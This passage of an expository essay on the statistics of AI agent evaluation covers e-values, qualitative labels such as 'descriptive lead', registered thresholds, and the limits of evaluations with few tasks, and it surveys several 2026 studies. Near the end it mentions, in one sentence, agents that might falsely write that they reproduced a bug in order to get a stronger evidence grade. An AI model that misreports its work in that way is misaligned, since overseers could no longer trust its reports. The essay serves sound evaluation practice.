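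The nine of these agents ranked just below the top four scored within 5 points of each other. If the paired differences between two agents' task scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, 89 tasks are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 9 points, but detecting a gap of 1 point would take about 7,000. A sequential test could quickly separate the best agents from the worst, but for most pairs of agents with adjacent ranks it would use all 89 tasks without reaching a conclusion.

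## When should a qualitative label replace a test result?

Some evaluations have too few tasks for any result to settle the question. A realistic task, with its own environment and automatic checks, may cost far more to build than to run, so an evaluator can end up with four tasks and ten runs of each. If the claim is about other tasks of the same kind, the unit of inference is the task, so the 40 runs give only four observations.

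Four observations are too few for most of the tests described so far. If a new agent beats an old one on all four tasks, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 1/16, which is above 0.05. A bet on each task's mean can at most double the wealth, so four tasks can multiply it by at most 16, short of the factor of 20 needed to reject at the 0.05 level. A t-test on the four paired differences could reject the null hypothesis. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) uses t-intervals, with one averaged difference per task. With four tasks, a 95% t-interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. It is reliable only if the differences are roughly normally distributed, and four differences are too few to check that.

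A *qualitative label* is a word from a defined list, such as "suggestive" or "undecided", that an evaluator reports without an error rate. The label is a last resort. An evaluator who can build more tasks should do that instead, and one who can't may still be able to test a narrower claim about these four tasks, for which extra runs do count. A benchmark with a modest number of tasks doesn't need a label either. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 19 tasks, and 19 task averages are enough for an ordinary paired test.

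### What an e-value from every run would suggest

In the earlier case, two agents are equally good on average, but the new one always beats the old one on half of the tasks and always loses on the other half. The evaluator draws four tasks, runs both agents ten times on each, and bets on every pair of runs with λ = 0.5. The ten runs on a task multiply the wealth by 1.25¹⁰ = 9.3 if the new agent wins and by 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056 if it loses. The last column gives the matching label from the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, which Vovk and Wang suggest as a rule of thumb for e-values.

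| Tasks won by the new agent | Probability | Final wealth | Jeffreys's word for the evidence against the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 7,523 | decisive |
| 3 | 25% | 45 | very strong |
| 2 | 38% | 0.28 | none (null hypothesis supported) |
| 0 or 1 | 31% | below 0.01 | none (null hypothesis supported) |

The final wealth qualifies as "very strong" or "decisive" evidence 31% of the time, although the null hypothesis is true. A real e-value would exceed 31.6, where "very strong" begins, at most 3.2% of the time. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, argue that e-values measure evidence well, partly because a given value means the same at any sample size. But this applies only to real e-values, which average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The final wealth here averages about 480, and labeling it does not correct that.

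Grades based on statistical tests can also be unreliable when trials are dependent. *CogArena* (2026) grades agents on behavioral experiments using tests that assume independent trials. Agents violate this assumption more than human participants do, because an agent that sees its own past actions tends to repeat them. Computing one test's p-value with a bootstrap instead changed four grades.

Verbal scales for strength of evidence are questionable even when the e-values are valid. Ramdas and Wang note that there are no universally agreed thresholds. Jeffreys calls evidence "substantial" from 3.2 and "strong" from 10, but a valid e-value can exceed 3.2 up to 32% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) describes how the labels vary between authors. Jeffreys calls a ratio of 5 "substantial", while Goodman calls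 it "weak". Jeffreys's "very strong" category begins at 32, a ratio that Royall calls only "strong".

Labels for the strength of a p-value don't transfer reliably to other measures of evidence. Jeffreys's rule equates a p-value of 0.05 with an e-value of 3.2, but *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) notes that this match can be arbitrary because it depends on the e-value's distribution. The strength of evidence from a given p-value also depends on the amount of data. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) describes a rough rule that the Bayes factor in favor of the null hypothesis is about 3 × p × √n, where n is the number of observations. For p = 0.04, this gives 0.6 with 25 observations, which is weak evidence against the null hypothesis, and 2.4 with 400, which is weak evidence for it.

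The bottom of Jeffreys's scale is the part least suited to e-values. Chugg and colleagues explain that an e-value below 1 does not generally support the null hypothesis, because the evaluator may have bet badly. The earlier bet of λ = 0.5 on an agent that solved 55% of tasks is an example.

### What a label can report

Evaluators use similar-looking words for three different things.

| What the word reports | Examples | Needs a valid test? |
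|---|---|---|
| A test reached a verdict | "confirmed", "supported" | yes |
| A test did not decide | "unresolved", "underpowered", "not shown" | yes |
| The data show a certain pattern | "descriptive only", "exploratory" | no |

A label that states a verdict is shorthand for a test result, and the test's error rate still applies. Labels for inconclusive results also depend on a valid test. BranchCert reports "undecided" when its test runs out of budget, and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports "no detected difference" when an interval contains zero. An evaluator with four tasks and no valid test can honestly use only a descriptive label, because even "undecided" would suggest that a valid test could have produced a verdict.

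### Registered words in "Lessons from Luck"

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied agents that write themselves lessons after each run. It tested whether the lesson from a good decision that failed by chance leads the agent to decide badly next time. The study used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task and two tools, one more reliable than the other. A model wrote a lesson from a scripted run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool. After a chance failure of the more reliable tool, models chose the less reliable one 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note.

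Before calling any model for the main study, Nakayashiki deposited and timestamped the rules for every word. Each of the two main effects receives one of these readings:

- "luck-carrying" if tests detect the effect and two further comparisons show that the lesson caused harm after the chance outcome
- "outcome-dependent" if tests detect the effect but one of these comparisons is not clearly positive
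- "bounded below 0.10" if tests show that the effect is smaller than 10 percentage points
- "unresolved" if none of these applies
- "descriptive only" if fewer than 200 worlds have complete results.

The 11 models gave 90,084 answers, but each test treats a world as one observation, so it has at most 256 observations. An effect counts as detected only if both a t-test and a betting test are significant. In simulations without any effect, the t-test alone made false detections up to 10.6% of the time, with the highest rate in a scenario where the expected effect varied between worlds. Requiring both tests kept the rate at or below 0.6% in every scenario.

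The betting test remains valid when worlds have different expected scores because it uses one fixed bet and the worlds are independent. If world w has an expected score of μ_w, the expected final wealth is the product of the factors 1 + λ(μ_w − m). When the average of the μ_w is at most m, these positive factors average at most 1, so their product can't exceed 1. For two worlds with expected scores of 0.6 and 0.4, m = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the expected wealth is 1.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.98. Stopping after the first world would give an expected wealth of 1.15, which exceeds 1, so the test is valid only at its planned end.

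Averaged over the models, the main effect was labelled "luck-carrying". For Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimated effect was 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 7.5, but the betting test gave a p-value of 0.051, so the registered label was "bounded below 0.10". That label is accurate about the upper limit, but a hurried reader could think it means there was no effect. It also depended on a single answer, in which the model named one tool but argued for the other. If Nakayashiki had counted the argument instead, the betting test would have detected the effect.

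Almost all of these labels depend on valid tests. The closest thing to a fallback is a comparison, registered as descriptive, between the 128 worlds whose records included a statement that failures are independent and the 128 whose records did not. The effect was 4.2 points with the statement and 18.1 points without it. Nakayashiki reports both effects with intervals but gives no verdict on the comparison.

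### Downgrading results that rest on few groups

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) reports tests of ways to improve models that choose one option from a list, such as the right department for a customer's message, and gives each result a status.

| Status | Rule |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A planned test passed with whole classes of items resampled, after correction for the other tests in its run |
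| Observed | The result turned up unplanned, or only a less strict test supports it |
| Secondary | The study set out to measure the size of the effect but fixed no pass mark |
| Not shown | A planned test did not pass, which "never means 'no effect'" |

Items with the same correct option tend to produce similar results, as do repeated runs on one task. The requirement to resample whole classes accounts for this dependence. To measure the effect of ignoring it, Bodner took real differences and gave each class a random sign, so that the true average effect was zero. Tests that treated items as independent then rejected the null hypothesis 38% to 46% of the time, at a nominal rate of 5%. After a stricter recheck, 15 of 25 earlier passes remained "confirmed", and the other ten became "observed".

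One of Bodner's results closely resembles an evaluation with few tasks, because it comes from many items but only eight classes. Giving a model last year's share of each option instead of the true current shares lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points. The loss did not pass the class-level test, so Bodner reports it as "observed". This label keeps a potentially important result visible without overstating it, but it also covers unplanned findings. A reader who sees only "observed" can't tell whether the result failed a test or was unplanned.

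### Labels computed by a formula

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that tests medical hypotheses on brain and heart scans. A fixed function, which the agents can't influence by argument, assigns one of four labels based on the p-value, the direction of the effect, and the power to detect the smallest effect that would matter.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
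| Supported | p < 0.05 in the predicted direction |
| Refuted | p < 0.05 in the opposite direction, or p ≥ 0.05 with power of at least 80% |
| Underpowered | p ≥ 0.05 with power below 80% |
| Invalid | The data can't test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

Under a simple yes-or-no scheme, a non-significant result from 13 patients with 38% power would count as a correct rejection of the hypothesis, even though it is almost no evidence against it. The separate label for low power prevents this common mistake.

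The label "refuted" can still be too strong. Suppose the smallest effect of interest is 10 points, the power is exactly 80%, and the observed effect is 6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13 points. The formula gives "refuted", although the interval includes effects larger than 10 points. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below 10.

A power formula also can't correct a wrong sample size. Suppose an agent evaluation has 40 runs across four tasks and looks for a difference of 20 points, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 40 points. Nearly all of that variation is between tasks, so the effective sample size is closer to four than to 40. If the evaluator enters 40, the calculated power is about 88%, and a non-significant result is labeled "refuted". If they enter four, the power is below 20%, and the label is "underpowered".

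### When all the signs agree

May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, used agreement in direction as evidence. They trained agents to write Python code in an environment that keeps variables from one step to the next, then moved them to one that erases variables between steps. With up to 80 tool calls per step, the average score fell from 0.77 in the familiar environment to 0.61 after the move. With a limit of 25 calls, it fell from 0.66 to 0.07.

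They repeated the training with different random seeds to check whether the tighter limit always made the mismatch worse than it was for agents trained the other way. Their main evidence across seeds is that the effect had the same sign for all three. Three fair coins all land the same way a quarter of the time, so this agreement alone is weak evidence. The large gap on 25 tasks is stronger evidence. The runs with extra seeds used only the first eight of these tasks, so they show that the result isn't an accident of one training run, but they add no new tasks.

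Counting how many results agree can be misleading when they all come from the same tasks. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated office software, reports that two effects of multi-service tasks had a consistent direction, one in 28 of 33 agent setups and the other in 30. If the benchmark's multi-service tasks happen to be unusually hard, most setups will do worse on them, whether or not such tasks are harder in general.

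Other evaluations with few repetitions limit what they claim. *ORAgentBench* (2026) has three repetitions of one agent and reports their standard deviation as a description of the spread, not as a confidence interval. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) labels its comparisons of agent memories "exploratory" and conditional on the tasks. Some of these comparisons have as few as three matched seeds. The paper also reports an exact sign-flip test on the differences, but with three seeds its two-sided p-value can't be below 0.25.

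### Four tasks, ten runs each

No published agent evaluation appears to have replaced an e-value with a qualitative label on the grounds that its runs share tasks. Some come close. *READY or Not* (2026), for example, records which runs belong to which task so that nobody counts runs of the same task as separate tasks. The following rule is therefore a proposal. It combines Nakayashiki's advance registration, the fixed formula of Stoffl and colleagues, and the agreement in direction that May and colleagues use.

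Before running anything, the evaluator picks four tasks, plans ten runs of each agent per task, and publishes this rule:

1. If each agent leads by at least 20 points on at least one task, the label is "mixed".
2. Otherwise, if an agent leads by at least 10 points on average and is ahead on at least three tasks, the label is "descriptive lead" for that agent.
3. In all other cases, the label is "no clear lead".

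The results must appear next to the label.

| Task | Old agent | New agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate a database | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +80 points |
| Restore a backup | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +60 points |
| Renew expired certificates | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +20 points |
| Find a memory leak | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −10 points |
| Mean | 32.5% | 70% | +37.5 points |

The evaluator labels the result a "descriptive lead" for the new agent. With the table, they state how they chose the tasks, which runs they excluded and why, and that the label has no error rate.

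If the evaluator had instead bet on each pair of runs with λ = 0.5, and the new agent had won 18 pairs and lost 3, the wealth would be 23.4, above the threshold of 20. Betting once per task gives a wealth of 1.4, or 3.1 with the largest possible bet. The 95% t interval for the mean difference runs from −27 to +102 points. Its upper end is impossible because no difference can exceed 100 points, which shows that the normal approximation works poorly with four tasks.

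A claim about these four tasks alone is much easier to support. If the runs are independent given the task, only the noise between runs matters, and the standard error is 8.5 points. The lead of 37.5 points is more than four times that, so the evaluator can report a valid test result for the fixed benchmark and use the label only for the pattern across tasks. If the runs influenced each other, for example through a shared memory, both claims may need the label.

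The rule can give one agent a "descriptive lead" even when the two are equally good. If both agents solve every task half the time, the new agent receives the label 11% of the time, and the old agent receives it equally often. The error can be more frequent when the difference between the agents varies across tasks. Suppose the new agent is 20 points better on 80% of tasks and 80 points worse on the rest, so the agents are equal on average. Four random tasks will all come from the favorable 80% with probability 0.8⁴ = 41%, and if ten runs measured the differences exactly, the new agent would then receive the label every time. No choice of thresholds can prevent this, because four tasks can easily miss a rare kind of task with large losses.

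### Do labels hide flexible judgment?

A critic can object that the evaluator chose the thresholds, and that other reasonable thresholds would have given a different label. In the example, the label becomes "mixed" if the old agent counts as ahead with a lead of 10 points instead of 20.

A test result can depend on how strict the success rule is, even when the rule is fixed in advance. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked AI research agents to propose small experiments and state beforehand what result would count as success. Four proposals tested the same hypothesis about errors in a model's predictions, and the three reviewers agreed that every result supported the hypothesis. However, only the proposals that had required a difference of 5 points succeeded. The fourth had required 8 points and failed. Success also depended on how cautious the agents were. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required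 the end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, and their sound experiments succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely required this.

Registering thresholds in advance stops the evaluator from choosing them to suit the results. The table lets readers apply their own thresholds, and the evaluator can also name the smallest change that would alter the label. The choice of tasks is harder to control. An evaluator who knows both agents well could pick four tasks that favor one of them and still follow every later rule, so the evaluator should explain the choice of tasks before the first run.

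### Do readers take labels for significance?

A more practical worry is that people will quote a "descriptive lead" as "significantly better". Bodner's summary table lists "observed" and "confirmed" results in the same column, so readers could easily treat them as lower and higher grades of proof.

The best defense against misleading labels is to reserve terms such as "better", "confirmed" and "strong evidence" for results supported by valid tests. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with software agents that collect evidence about code, using fixed rules to grade each piece of evidence as "open", "filled", "cited" or "witnessed". "Cited" means only that the agent referred to a line of code that exists, not that the line supports its claim. Evidence is graded "witnessed" only if the surrounding software runs the code and records the result, so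 an agent can't get this grade just by writing that it reproduced a bug.

Readers can misread even a carefully worded label, especially when it appears without its table. When the table is likely to be left out, as in a leaderboard column or a press release, "ahead on 3 of 4 tasks" is safer than "descriptive lead", because anyone who repeats it also repeats how few tasks there were.
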